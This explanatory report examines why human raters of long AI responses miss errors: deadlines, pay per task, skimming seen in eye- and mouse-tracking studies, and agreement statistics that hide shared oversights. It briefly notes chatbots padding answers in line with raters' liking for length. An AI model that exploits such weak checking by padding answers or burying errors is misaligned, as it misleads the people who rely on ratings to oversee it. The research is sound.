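# Reading burden, skimming and missed errors when people rate long AI responses

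## What are raters asked to do with a long response?

A large language model takes a request, called the prompt, and returns text, called the response. The companies that build these models need a way to tell good responses from bad ones. A program can do this when the prompt has one right answer, as in arithmetic. For most other prompts, such as requests to explain a treaty, compare two treatments or summarise a report, developers have relied on raters. A rater is a person whom a developer or researcher pays or recruits to judge responses. Developers train models on raters' judgments, and researchers use them to measure which of several models is better.

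Both uses assume that the rater has read and understood the response. That assumption is safe for a two-sentence answer but much less safe for one of several hundred words, which a rater may have only a few minutes to read.

Raters vary in number and expertise. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training method ChatGPT later followed, OpenAI hired about 40 people through the labour platforms Upwork and Scale AI, as *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022) recounts. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger project, a public dataset from the chip company NVIDIA with over 40,000 comparisons made by more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. Its raters needed a relevant degree to rate science questions and experience as software engineers to rate code. Other studies use crowdworkers, who are hired per task through an online platform and may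 have no special knowledge of the topic.

### What the task looks like

Under the public HelpSteer3 guidelines, a rater sees a conversation that ends in a prompt, followed by two responses from different models. The rater scores each response from 1 to 5 on correctness and completeness, clarity, complexity of language, wordiness and overall helpfulness, and can tick boxes such as "Contains incorrect information". The rater then writes 50 to 250 words justifying each helpfulness score and chooses one of seven options: either response is slightly better, better or much better, or neither is valid. Raters may use a search engine to check facts but may not use AI tools. Responses average 1,695 characters each and the preceding conversation averages 2,638, so one comparison means reading about 6,000 characters, or roughly a thousand words, before checking any facts.

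Many tasks ask for less. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants saw two responses side by side and marked on a five-point scale which they would rather receive; notes were optional. Other tasks put specific questions before the overall choice. Raters for *PrivacyAlign* (2026) first marked whether each response leaked sensitive information or left out something the task needed, then chose the response they preferred. Raters in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) could choose A, B, a tie, or "both bad", and their task was easier in one respect because they saw the correct answer next to the two responses. These differences matter for long texts because raters who can only make a single choice cannot report an error that did not change it.

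### From a choice to a trained model

A preference label records which of two responses a rater judged better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method of that name (RLHF), describes how these labels are used in three steps. Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions. They collect preference labels and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response raters would prefer. Then they train the first model to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

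The usual reward model gives each response a score, r. It estimates the chance that a rater prefers A to B as 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), and training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the labels. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means about 88 per cent. The formula uses only the difference between the scores and has no term for truth, so a false response that beats another false response still gets the higher score. Lambert notes that the "chosen" answer in a pair is often incorrect but better than its rival. Developers also often reduce a graded choice to a plain "A over B" before training, which can discard most of the detail a rater supplies.

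### Three jobs in one rating

An invented example shows the work that one label requires. Suppose the prompt asks how the Suez Canal came to be built. Response A has 600 words in eight paragraphs. Its only error is in the fifth paragraph, which gives the canal's opening year as 1867 instead of 1869. Response B has 250 words and gives the right year, but leaves out most of the politics. To compare them properly, a rater has to read both responses, check their claims, and weigh the findings to reach a verdict.

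A rater can fail to read a response properly without anyone noticing. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) uses 250 words a minute as the average silent reading speed for college students. At that speed, response A takes almost two and a half minutes to read. A rater in a hurry might read the opening, glance down the page and read the last paragraph. This is skimming, which means reading only part of a text or reading it too fast to take in each claim. A rater who skims response A this way would not see the year 1867, so they could not question it.

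A rater who reads every word still has to check the claims, which are single statements that can each be true or false on their own. A 600-word history response might contain forty. The wrong year for the canal's opening is plausible, and nothing in the wording marks it as an error. To catch it, the rater must already know the right year or choose that claim to look up. A careful rater could verify ten other claims, find them all correct, and reasonably conclude that the response is reliable.

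Finally, the rater weighs any errors against the rest of the response, and the right outcome is debatable. A rater who has found the wrong year may still prefer response A because it explains so much more. The HelpSteer3 guidelines would probably allow that. Under them, raters should judge errors by their overall impact, not their number. In the guidelines' example, a response that names the right winner of Euro 2024 but gets the date and city wrong should beat one that names the wrong winner and gets the rest right. The rater should be stricter on the separate correctness scale. A score of 4 requires a response with no misleading information, so response A deserves a 3 at best.

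In all three cases, the rater can give the same preference label, A over B. The rater who skimmed and the rater who read without checking both missed the error. The third rater found it and judged it minor, but people who use the label won't know that unless the form has a place to record errors. A rater can also skim both responses, pick B because it is short, and by luck give the label a strict fact-checker would have given.

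In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error in model responses and a different group to score the same responses for overall quality. They then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The second group may not have cared much about factual errors, or may not have noticed them, and the study's design cannot separate the two explanations.

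### Agreement is not accuracy

Researchers rarely know the correct judgment of a response, so they commonly report how often raters agree. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two raters give the same judgment, but some of this agreement happens by chance. If two raters each choose 90 per cent of responses at random and mark them as free of errors, they will agree about 82 per cent of the time.

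Chance-corrected measures subtract the agreement expected by chance and give the share of the remaining possible agreement that the raters reached, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Cohen's kappa is the best known, and its weighted form counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Gwet's AC1 has the same structure but estimates chance agreement differently, which keeps the score from dropping sharply when nearly every item gets the same mark. The two measures can therefore give very different results. If the two raters above agree on 91 per cent of responses, their kappa is 0.5 and their AC1 is 0.89.

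Even after correction for chance, agreement between raters does not measure accuracy, which is how often their judgments are right. In a set of 100 responses, suppose 60 are clean, 20 have a glaring error and 20 have a wrong date buried in the fifth paragraph. Two raters each catch every glaring error and miss every buried one. They agree on all 100 responses, so kappa and AC1 both equal 1, but they are right on only 80. Their false positive rate, the share of wrong responses that they judge correct, is 50 per cent. Chance correction removes agreement that comes from luck but not agreement that comes from overlooking the same errors, and raters have many chances to do that in a long text.

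In a study by Hosking and colleagues, agreement between crowdworkers (AC1) was 0.94 on whether a response refused the request, which is easy to see at a glance, and 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error. The researchers call both figures good. But when they carefully checked a subset of responses themselves, they found that the crowdworkers had underestimated the rate of factual errors.

High agreement can also come from how a project selects its data. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for the HelpSteer3 dataset, but they collected three to five ratings per comparison, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the comparison if even those were far apart. This is a sensible way to remove careless ratings, but it could also remove the one rater who checked a fact. Projects can also select raters for agreement before they start work. According to *Three Models of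 RLHF Annotation* (2026), OpenAI tended to turn away candidates for the InstructGPT work who agreed with its researchers less than 75 per cent of the time. Such a test makes ratings more accurate only where the researchers had checked the facts.

Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had five experts, four of them with doctorates, rank research reports in sets of three, which took 45 to 50 minutes per set. Pairs of experts agreed on only 55 per cent of comparisons, partly because they had different priorities. One expert's rankings followed how relevant and complete a report was, while another put more weight on whether citations backed the claims. Individual raters are also inconsistent. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their comparisons three days later, they preferred the same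 response 68 per cent of the time. None of this shows that anyone missed an error, since two raters can both notice a wrong year and disagree about how much it matters.

### Where people still rate, and how much they have to read

As of 2026, human raters share the work with machines. In mathematics and programming, developers can often check a response automatically. Elsewhere they use a second language model as the judge, sometimes with a rubric, a list of criteria for the particular prompt. Lambert writes that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, while a model's judgment costs less than a cent. But he finds that machine feedback has not fully replaced human data, and reports that companies across the industry see human data as a major technical advantage.

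Researchers also use human ratings to check model judges. Hwang and colleagues identified 17 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems) for AI-written research reports, 12 of which validate their model judges against human scores. In *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a model decides whether each report covers each item on a long list, and the researchers compare a portion of its decisions with human labels. Human preference is also a measure in its own right. In *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026), an account of one team's entries in a public evaluation of search-based AI systems, human preferences diverged from a measure of how much relevant information the reports contained.

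How much text a rater faces depends heavily on the kind of task. Ordinary chat replies can be short enough that skimming is not much of a worry. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a test with simulated users, found that the median first reply ranged from 43 to 57 words for five OpenAI models and from 69 to 178 words for 13 models from other companies. The average HelpSteer3 response is nearly 300 words long, and the two RMIT systems wrote reports averaging 805 and 951 words. Systems that search the web and write up what they find can write much longer reports. In tests by Huang and colleagues, mean report length ranged from 1,523 words for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 5,273 for Claude Opus 5 and 8,987 for Perplexity's research system. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), which collected reports during 2025, found that most such systems averaged more than ten thousand characters per report.

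### Liking length and failing to check it

People who worry about long responses often conflate two claims. The first is that raters prefer longer answers, so models learn to pad. The second is that raters fail to check longer answers, so errors get through. On the first claim, *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) found that chatbots still add avoidable text to simple factual answers, and describes this as consistent with preferences that favour length. The RMIT comparison found no association between length and preference, but it covered only 17 topics and could easily have missed a moderate one.

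We can't tell from either result whether raters checked the responses. A rater who likes detail may verify every line, while one who dislikes long answers may choose the shorter response without reading either. The usual ways of countering a preference for length don't address checking either. HelpSteer3 raters should lean towards the shorter response when two are tied, and the raters in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* could consider length only when responses were otherwise equal. A rater can follow either rule without noticing the year 1867.

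Reading burden is a problem when raters fail to check a long response. Measuring that failure requires responses with known errors and a record of whether the rater found them. It can't be measured by counting how often the longer response wins.

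## How much can a rater read and check in the time allowed?

A rater's ability to catch a wrong year in a long response depends first on how much time they have. Most public information about how long raters get comes from leaked documents, interviews with workers and surveys by labour groups. It is patchy, and much of it concerns Google.

### Time limits for Google's raters in 2023

Contractors who rated responses from Google's Bard chatbot, later renamed Gemini, had as little as three minutes to audit an answer, according to internal documents described in *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023, Bloomberg). The report also drew on interviews with six contractors. Pay started at $14 an hour, and raters without special expertise judged answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws.

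The guidelines required raters to make sure that a response contained no inaccurate or misleading information, but allowed them to rely on what they already knew or a quick web search: "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." In one worked example, a response to the question "Who is Michael Jackson?" dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988, and this counted as a minor error. A rater who followed the guidelines would have treated the wrong year for the Suez Canal much the same way, and had little reason to look for it.

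Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating*, citing a 2023 investigation by Insider, reports that raters had between 60 seconds and several minutes to choose the better of two responses. Some raters told Insider that they ended up guessing, especially on technical topics. One described the job as three hours of research for a 60-second task.

Alba reports that Ed Stackhouse, a rater employed by the contractor Appen, wrote to Congress in May 2023 that the pace of review could make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous". That September, in *Statement from Ed Stackhouse, Google rater, AI worker*, Stackhouse (2023) said that raters often had two or three minutes for a task that took ten to verify. Those who took too long could lose access to their accounts, and so to paid work, for days or weeks. On the same day, eight members of Congress wrote to nine technology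 companies about the conditions of data workers and asked whether each company had a process to ensure that workers had enough time per task to be accurate (Senator Markey's office, 2023).

Google disputed parts of this account. It told Bloomberg that some workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation instead, that ratings don't directly affect its models' output, and that it has many other ways of improving accuracy. It disputed that an automated system flagged workers for being slow, and said that its suppliers, as the employers, set pay, hours and tasks. The point about tone matters most here, because three minutes may be enough to judge the tone of a short answer. But it doesn't fully answer the complaint, since the guidelines Bloomberg saw asked raters to look out for inaccurate information.

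### Five minutes in 2025, and some slower work

For their report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the campaign group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a trade union for workers at Google's parent company, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Of those surveyed, 69 per cent had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of this group said the target was often too short for accurate work. One contractor on Google projects checked facts all day, with five minutes per task. A former worker for Outlier, which supplies AI training data, described projects with a five-minute average where some tasks required reading, grading and commenting on an essay's worth of text.

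The survey's percentages may overstate the problem. The organisers recruited through social media and workers' networks, both organisations campaign for better conditions, and the sample included people who moderate content or write text instead of rating it. The individual accounts are stronger evidence because they come from people at different firms and match the time limits in the documents Bloomberg saw.

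According to the same report, Google also changed its policy on specialist topics in late 2024. Raters could previously pass on a response they lacked the expertise to judge, but Google began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. These raters need more time per claim because they can catch fewer errors from memory.

Some rating is much slower, such as the expert ranking of research reports for Hwang and colleagues. One Outlier rater interviewed by Nieman Lab mostly works in 30-minute blocks, reviewing chat histories against a rubric for about $17 to $20 an hour.

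Reports from 2026 also describe more varied work. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of contractors who rate ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI. They read a real user's prompt, summarise what the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of responses. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that the people who review contractors' work treat very fast completion as a possible sign of AI use, so a rater on such a project can get into trouble for working too quickly. Other contractors no longer compare responses. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature on people who train AI, follows a writer hired through the data company Mercor. For each task, she wrote a prompt, an ideal response and a detailed list of criteria, which took several hours.

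Pay varies as widely as time. The median in the 2025 survey was $15 an hour. *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025) reports on a WIRED investigation into Google's "super raters", many of whom have advanced degrees. The contractor GlobalLogic paid $28 to $32 an hour to those it employed directly and $18 to $22 to those hired through subcontractors for the same work. Google again replied that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were responsible for working conditions, and said it audits its suppliers. The median rate advertised on AITraining.jobs (*AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, 2026) was $50 an hour in December 2026, but that covers every kind of AI training work, including jobs for programmers and subject experts. An hourly rate also doesn't show how many minutes a rater gets for each response.

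### Reading time alone

Brysbaert's 2019 review, *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Adults reading English non-fiction silently averaged 238 words a minute, and most fell between 175 and 300. That average is lower than the 300 words a minute that textbooks often give.

At the average speed, a rater can read 714 words in three minutes, enough for one 600-word response with about half a minute to spare. Two such responses would take just over five minutes, so a rater with a five-minute limit would run out of time before checking any claims or writing feedback. The same two responses take almost seven minutes at 175 words a minute and four minutes at 300. A typical HelpSteer3 comparison is roughly a thousand words and takes a little over four minutes to read once at the average speed.

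These figures probably overestimate how fast raters read, because most participants in the studies were university students. One study found an average of 248 words a minute for students and 218 for people from the wider community. People reading English as a second language are also slower, which matters for projects that recruit around the world.

Brysbaert's review covers people reading for comprehension or pleasure. It leaves out studies of proofreading and of studying a text to retrieve facts, which are closer to what a careful rater does. It does describe some older speed tests in which people had to mark a word that didn't fit the rest of a paragraph. Students read about 309 words a minute with easy texts. With harder texts, averages were 212 on one test and between 130 and 154 on another. At 154 words a minute, two 600-word responses take almost eight minutes. That task was easier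 than fact-checking in one respect, because readers could spot the odd word from the paragraph itself, without looking anything up.

The arithmetic gives the minimum time for a full reading, and cannot show whether raters skim when they have less.

### Checking a few claims out of many

Suppose a response contains n claims, m of them false. A rater has time to check k claims, picks them at random, and always judges them correctly. How likely is the rater to find at least one error?

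There are C(n, k) ways to choose k claims from n. The rater finds nothing if all k come from the n − m true claims, and there are C(n − m, k) ways for that to happen. The chance of finding at least one error is therefore:

1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

If a short response makes ten claims and two are false, a rater who checks five has a 78 per cent chance of finding an error. If the response makes forty claims and two are false, checking five gives a 24 per cent chance, and the rater would need to check 21 to get back to 78 per cent. With a single error, as in the Suez Canal example, the formula reduces to k/n, the share of claims checked. Checking five claims out of forty finds the wrong year one time in eight, and checking ten finds it one time in four.

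But longer responses may well contain more errors. If a fifth of the claims are false at either length, the forty-claim response has eight errors, and a rater who checks five claims has a 69 per cent chance of finding at least one. The chance is 78 per cent for the shorter response, so length seems to make little difference on this measure.

The share of errors found, by contrast, differs greatly between the two responses. A rater who checks k of n claims finds on average k/n of the errors, however many there are. That is 50 per cent for the ten-claim response and 12.5 per cent for the forty-claim one. The rater finds an average of one error in each, but misses one in the short response and seven in the long one.

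The measure that matters depends on the rating form. If raters only have to tick a box such as "Contains incorrect information", finding one error is enough. Comparing two responses is harder, because the rater needs some idea of how many errors each contains. Suppose two responses make forty claims each, and one has eight errors while the other has two. A rater who checks five claims in each will find more errors in the worse response only 59 per cent of the time. The rater will find equal numbers 33 per cent of the time, usually none or one in each. In the remaining 8 per cent, the better response will look worse.

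So far the number of checks has stayed fixed, but a rater with a deadline can make fewer checks as the text gets longer, because reading takes up more of the time. The table below assumes a five-minute limit, a reading speed of 238 words a minute, one claim for every 15 words and 30 seconds per check. The claim rate and checking time are illustrative, and many real checks take longer. The words can be in one response or split between two.

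| Words to read | Reading time | Claims | Checks that fit | Share of claims checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 38 s | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| 300 | 1 min 16 s | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| 600 | 2 min 31 s | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| 900 | 3 min 47 s | 60 | 2 | 3% |
| 1,200 | 5 min 3 s | 80 | 0 | 0% |

Doubling the text from 300 to 600 words cuts the share of claims checked by more than two-thirds. A longer deadline raises that share considerably. In ten minutes, Stackhouse's estimate of how long verification takes, a rater could check 14 of the 40 claims in a 600-word text, or 35 per cent.

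The formula can be wrong in either direction because raters don't choose claims at random. A rater who knows the subject will go straight to the sentence that looks odd and do much better than the formula predicts. A rater who doesn't may check whatever comes first or is easiest to look up, and do worse if the errors are elsewhere. A single search can also settle several claims. For example, one encyclopaedia article on the Suez Canal would cover most of a short history of it.

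Raters can also check a false claim without recognising that it is false. If a rater recognises only 80 per cent of the false claims they check, the chance of finding at least one of the two errors drops from 78 to 66 per cent in the ten-claim response and from 24 to 19 per cent in the forty-claim response. The formula is useful for seeing how length and time interact, but it does not predict how many errors real raters miss.

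### What pay per task rewards

A deadline limits how much a rater can check, and the way a project pays affects how much of that time they use. If a task pays a fixed $1.25, a rater who spends five minutes on it earns $15 an hour. One who spends ten minutes earns $7.50 an hour, and one who finishes in two and a half minutes earns $30 an hour, provided another task is waiting. But in a survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, two-thirds of workers spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks.

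Hourly pay can have a similar effect if it stops at the time target. A rater for the contractor Telus said in an interview for the same study that someone who spends ten minutes on a five-minute task gets paid for five. The former Outlier worker described tasks that expired after an hour, after which the worker received nothing. Under these rules, a rater earns nothing extra for looking up another fact after the target time, and risks the whole payment by doing so near the final limit. With uncapped hourly pay, the rater would earn their normal wage for that extra check.

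Whoever sets the price or the target may not intend any of this. The Nation notes that even well-meaning employers can underestimate how long a task takes, particularly if they have never done it themselves. Applying the same target to short and long responses also leaves raters the least spare time on the longest ones, where they need it most.

Survey research offers an account of how people respond to such conditions. In a 1991 paper on how people answer survey questions, Jon Krosnick borrowed the term "satisficing" from the economist Herbert Simon, who used it for settling on a good enough option instead of searching for the best one. Krosnick argued that to answer a question well, a person has to work out what it means, search their memory for relevant information, combine it into a judgment, and express that judgment using the options given. Weak satisficing means taking all these steps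 with less care, while strong satisficing means skipping the search and judgment and either picking an answer that looks reasonable or choosing at random. Krosnick expected more satisficing when the task was harder and when people had less ability or motivation to do it well.

Krosnick's account of satisficing might apply to rating. A long response makes the task harder, and an unfamiliar subject leaves the rater less able to do it. Raters who aren't paid for extra time are also less motivated to be careful. Weak satisficing would mean reading both responses quickly and looking up one or two claims. Strong satisficing would mean choosing the response that looks more thorough, or guessing, as some of Google's raters said they did. One contractor told Cox that they either chose at random without looking at the results or deliberately picked the worst response. Choosing at random fits Krosnick's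 account, but deliberately picking the worst response doesn't, because it is sabotage.

Applying the theory to raters is still an inference, because Krosnick was writing about people who answer questions about their attitudes, usually for no pay and with no one checking the answers. Raters face checks on their work. The Telus rater's employer tests raters weekly with quality-control tasks, and a GlobalLogic worker described a required accuracy of 97 per cent. Such checks should discourage careless rating, though perhaps less than they could, since only 14 per cent of the workers surveyed said their employer's performance standards were completely clear. The documents establish some of the deadlines, and workers describe how they felt about them, but neither source measures how much less a rater checks when a task pays a fixed amount.

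Fast work isn't always careless. Bloomberg's report describes a response to a request for words that could be made from seven letters. The response listed "wagon" and then "WOKE" 42 times. A rater could fairly reject it in a few seconds, so a short completion time is weak evidence of satisficing unless the task needed more time.

Time pressure may also affect who rates the long responses. More than 60 per cent of the workers surveyed said they at least occasionally skipped or escalated a task because the time target was too short, and 33 per cent did so frequently every week. If careful raters are the ones who skip, a larger share of long responses will go to people who are willing to hurry. But Stackhouse said that raters could be locked out for skipping too many tasks, as they could for working too slowly. That would push some careful raters to submit judgments they had not had time to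 check.

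## Do raters skim, and how can it be measured?

Tight deadlines give raters a reason to skim, and the few studies that have recorded people reading responses suggest that many do, even when the texts are fairly short. They usually read the beginning of a response and skip more towards the end. Most of these studies compared reading behaviour with agreement and did not plant errors for raters to find, so it is harder to say how many errors raters miss because they skim.

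### Which parts of a response raters read

The most detailed evidence comes from *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in which raters had to uncover the text with a mouse as they read. The researchers recruited 300 native English speakers through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and paid each $3 to complete a tutorial and ten comparisons. Three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs of responses, which came from a public preference dataset. The researchers left out the longest tenth of the dataset, so a prompt and its two responses totaled at most 825 words, and 356 on average.

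All the text on the screen was blurred, and moving the cursor over a word brought it into focus. The software logged how long the cursor stayed on each word, and the researchers counted a word as read after at least 160 milliseconds. By that measure, raters read 55 per cent of the words in the responses and 59 per cent of those in the prompts. People rarely pause on words like "a" and "the", so these figures don't mean that raters ignored almost half the text.

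Raters skipped few words at the start of a response and more as it went on, especially in the response they rejected, although they were told to read both carefully. They skipped an average of 21.7 words in rejected responses and 15.6 in chosen ones. These counts must use a narrower definition of skipping than the coverage figure, which would imply about 60 unread words in a typical response. The researchers conclude that raters often make up their minds partway through.

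A rater can sensibly stop reading a response that is plainly worse after three sentences, because the rest is unlikely to change their choice. Stopping early is riskier with the response they prefer, because an unread error could change that choice.

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3. Its 59 crowdworkers chose topics from a list and asked questions about them, then rated the responses while webcam software estimated where they were looking. With short responses, the workers quickly reached the end and went back over what they had read. With longer ones, they spent more of their time on the early part and moved through the text more slowly.

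The crowdworkers differed widely around these averages. Some read steadily to the end, some stopped partway and went back, and some barely read the response. The last group was probably larger among the 83 workers originally recruited. Chang and colleagues removed 24 of them after checking how much text they had looked at and how well they could summarise the conversation. But those 24 had completed only 9.4 per cent of the tasks, so including them would have had little effect on the averages.

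### Slow reading and disagreement

In the mouse-tracking study, raters reread at least one section in 54 per cent of comparisons. A section counted as reread if the rater left it and later came back for at least one second. Raters returned to the response they chose in 38 per cent of comparisons and to the one they rejected in 25 per cent. When they reread anything, they usually finished on the response they chose, which suggests a final check before submitting. In about 18 per cent of comparisons, they went back and forth between the two responses.

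Agreement between raters was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a chance-corrected measure of agreement) of 0.25. Rereading was more common among raters who agreed with each other, while going back and forth was more common among those who disagreed. Raters who disagreed also moved between sections slightly more often (2.56 times against 2.42) and spent longer on each word (338 milliseconds against 315).

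Pairs that are hard to compare can both slow raters down and divide them, so a link between slow reading and disagreement doesn't show that slow reading makes judgments worse. Suppose half the pairs are easy, and raters spend 300 milliseconds per word on them and agree 90 per cent of the time. The other half are hard, and raters spend 345 milliseconds per word and agree 50 per cent of the time. Suppose also that, on any given pair, slow and fast readers agree with others equally often. Across all the pairs, raters who agree will average 316 milliseconds per word and raters who disagree will average 338. This is almost exactly the difference de Langis and colleagues found, even though reading speed has no effect on judgment in this example.

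Some direct evidence suggests that problematic texts take longer to read. In *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026), five people judged whether they could understand and use 300 replies from AI agents. The median reading time was 85 seconds for replies that most of the five failed and 50 seconds for replies that most passed. To test whether slow reading itself affects judgment, researchers would need to compare fast and slow raters on the same pairs of responses, or randomly assign people different amounts of time.

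The rereading result should also be interpreted cautiously. Rereading may help people reach the same judgment, or careful raters may be more likely both to reread and to agree.

Raters who agreed read almost the same share of the words (58 per cent) as those who disagreed (57 per cent). De Langis and colleagues conclude from this that skimming doesn't necessarily harm the quality of ratings. But they measured quality by agreement, and raters who miss the same errors can still agree.

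### Chosen and rejected responses in an eye-tracking laboratory

In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of 24 people as they compared responses in a laboratory. All the participants had at least a master's degree. The 360 prompts and 720 responses came from OASST1, a crowdsourced dataset in which people wrote both the user's and the assistant's messages. For each prompt, the researchers picked the two responses whose ratings differed most.

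Three participants worked on each set of 45 prompts. Each judged 30 and could skip up to 15 they felt unqualified to assess, an option many paid raters lack. They read the prompt, read and rated one response, did the same for the other, and then chose between them. The responses averaged only 58 words, and participants' eyes did not stop on about 51 per cent of them. As with the cursor, this is not evidence that they skipped half the content.

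Participants spent more time per word on rejected responses than on chosen ones. Their eyes also stopped more often per word, and their first look at a word lasted longer. These differences were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, but they remained when the researchers looked only at pairs on which all three readers made the same choice.

This is compatible with the mouse-tracking study, where raters skipped more of the responses they rejected, because someone can read less of a text and still spend longer on each word they do read. The studies also used different labels. In the mouse-tracking study, raters had rejected the responses themselves, whereas Lopez-Cardona and colleagues used OASST1's original labels, so some of their participants may have preferred the "rejected" response. The chosen responses in OASST1 were also longer. Readers may look longer at a sentence because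 they like it, find it badly written or suspect that it's wrong, and the eye-tracking data don't show which.

### Getting faster over a session

Raters usually judge many items in a row and tend to speed up as they go. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people in the United States each checked ten greenhouse gas emissions figures that they believed an AI system had taken from company reports. For each figure, which gave one type of emissions in one year, they saw a table of emissions and had to say whether the figure was correct. They spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three items and 48 seconds on each of the last seven.

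Practice could explain the drop, since people had to learn the rules and get used to the tables. Fatigue could also explain it, if people became bored and checked less carefully. The order of the tables may have contributed too, because everyone saw the same three first, and those may have taken longer to check. Practice seems more likely than fatigue to explain most of the drop, because all ten items took only about nine minutes.

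Other studies of crowdworkers suggest that speeding up can be a sign of either learning or fatigue. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) found that people judging whether statements were true got faster over the first four statements and then kept a steady pace, which the researchers interpreted as learning. *Social Turing Tests* (2012) found that experts and crowdworkers both got faster at spotting fake social-media profiles, but the crowdworkers also tended to become less accurate, which looks more like fatigue. Researchers therefore need to track accuracy as well as speed over a session.

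The greenhouse gas task also differs from rating a long response. People knew which single number to check, and the table they needed was on the same screen. A rater with a long response has to choose which claims to check and then find the evidence. People also spent only nine minutes checking tables, which is weak evidence of how someone rating long responses will work after three hours.

### What people lose when they skim

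Research on reading gives a better idea of what people miss when they skim. Duggan and Payne (2009), in *Text Skimming*, gave students articles of just over 3,000 words and about five minutes to read them, so finishing would have required reading 600 words a minute. In one condition, students could skim the whole article, and in the other, they could see only half of it and read that half at their normal speed. Everyone then judged whether 54 statements were consistent with the full article. Some statements covered important ideas, some covered minor details, and some required an inference from the text.

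In the first experiment, skimmers did better than half-text readers on the important ideas but no better on the details or inferences. They were also more likely to answer "true", whether or not the statement was true. The benefit of skimming disappeared when the comparison group read half of every paragraph instead of half the article, and again when the article was laid out like a website with few links between pages. It returned when the researchers added more links. The bias towards "true" appeared in only two of the four experiments.

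Eye-tracking in one of the experiments showed that skimmers spent more time on the first half of each paragraph than on the second, and more on paragraphs near the top of the page. Duggan and Payne explain this as satisficing, the same habit Krosnick described in survey answers. Skimmers read a paragraph until they stop getting enough new information from it, then jump to the next one. *Skim reading by satisficing*, a later analysis of the same eye movements, found that readers could direct their attention to the most important information, which helped them remember the text.

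A rater who skims this way could understand the gist of a response but miss a wrong year in the middle of a paragraph. In texts as short as most responses, skimmers may retain even the main ideas less well. Duggan and Payne describe four experiments that Masson published in 1982, using texts of 400 to 1,000 words. As people read faster, their memory for important and unimportant statements got worse by about the same amount.

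These experiments tested whether people remembered what a text said, and a rater also has to judge whether it is true.

### Completion time, gaze and cursor movements

Completion time is the easiest measure to collect, but it is often inaccurate. *TurkScanner* (2019) points out that the time between accepting and finishing a task can include breaks and work on other tasks. Counting only the time when the task's browser tab is active avoids that problem but misses work in other tabs, where raters do much of their fact-checking. A rater who spent four minutes looking up the Suez Canal could therefore appear to have rushed. *Exploring Microtask Crowdsourcing as a Means of Fault Localization* (2016) also cites research showing that some workers deliberately adjust their times to avoid seeming too fast.

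Even an accurately measured time is hard to interpret. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared pairs of 450-word stories and rated them on six qualities. Their median times per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. Reading all 900 words in 108 seconds would require a speed of 500 words a minute, about twice the average in Brysbaert's review, and would leave no time for the ratings. That suggests skimming, but the researchers note that one of their fast readers was a professional reader with an English degree.

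Studies that compare time with accuracy also find no simple relationship. *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015) reports that both very fast and very slow crowdworkers tend to be less accurate. Beck and colleagues found almost no correlation between time and accuracy. After adjusting for people's backgrounds and attitudes to AI, however, they found that those who spent longer were more accurate overall and accepted fewer wrong numbers, but also rejected more correct ones.

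Gaze data can show roughly which part of a response a rater looked at, but often not which words. In *Unknown Word Detection for English as a Second Language (ESL) Learners* (2025), some participants reported that the eye tracker was off by one to three lines even after calibration. A researcher then couldn't tell whether a rater had looked at an incorrect year in the response or at the line below it. People also look at words for different reasons. Participants in *From Gaze to Guidance* (2026), a study of an AI assistant that responds to eye movements, said the assistant sometimes treated rereading or skimming as confusion when they were verifying something or already knew the material.

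Cursor data is more precise when raters have to uncover the text, but uncovering it changes how they read. Some participants in a pilot for the mouse-tracking study complained that it slowed them down. In the main study, the times per word correspond to about 180 to 190 words a minute, well below Brysbaert's average of 238. Chang and colleagues found that on an ordinary page, the cursor followed the eyes closely on longer responses, where people had to scroll, but only weakly on short ones. An ordinary cursor can therefore show how far down a long response someone got, but is much less useful for showing which sentences they read.

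### Attention checks and verification

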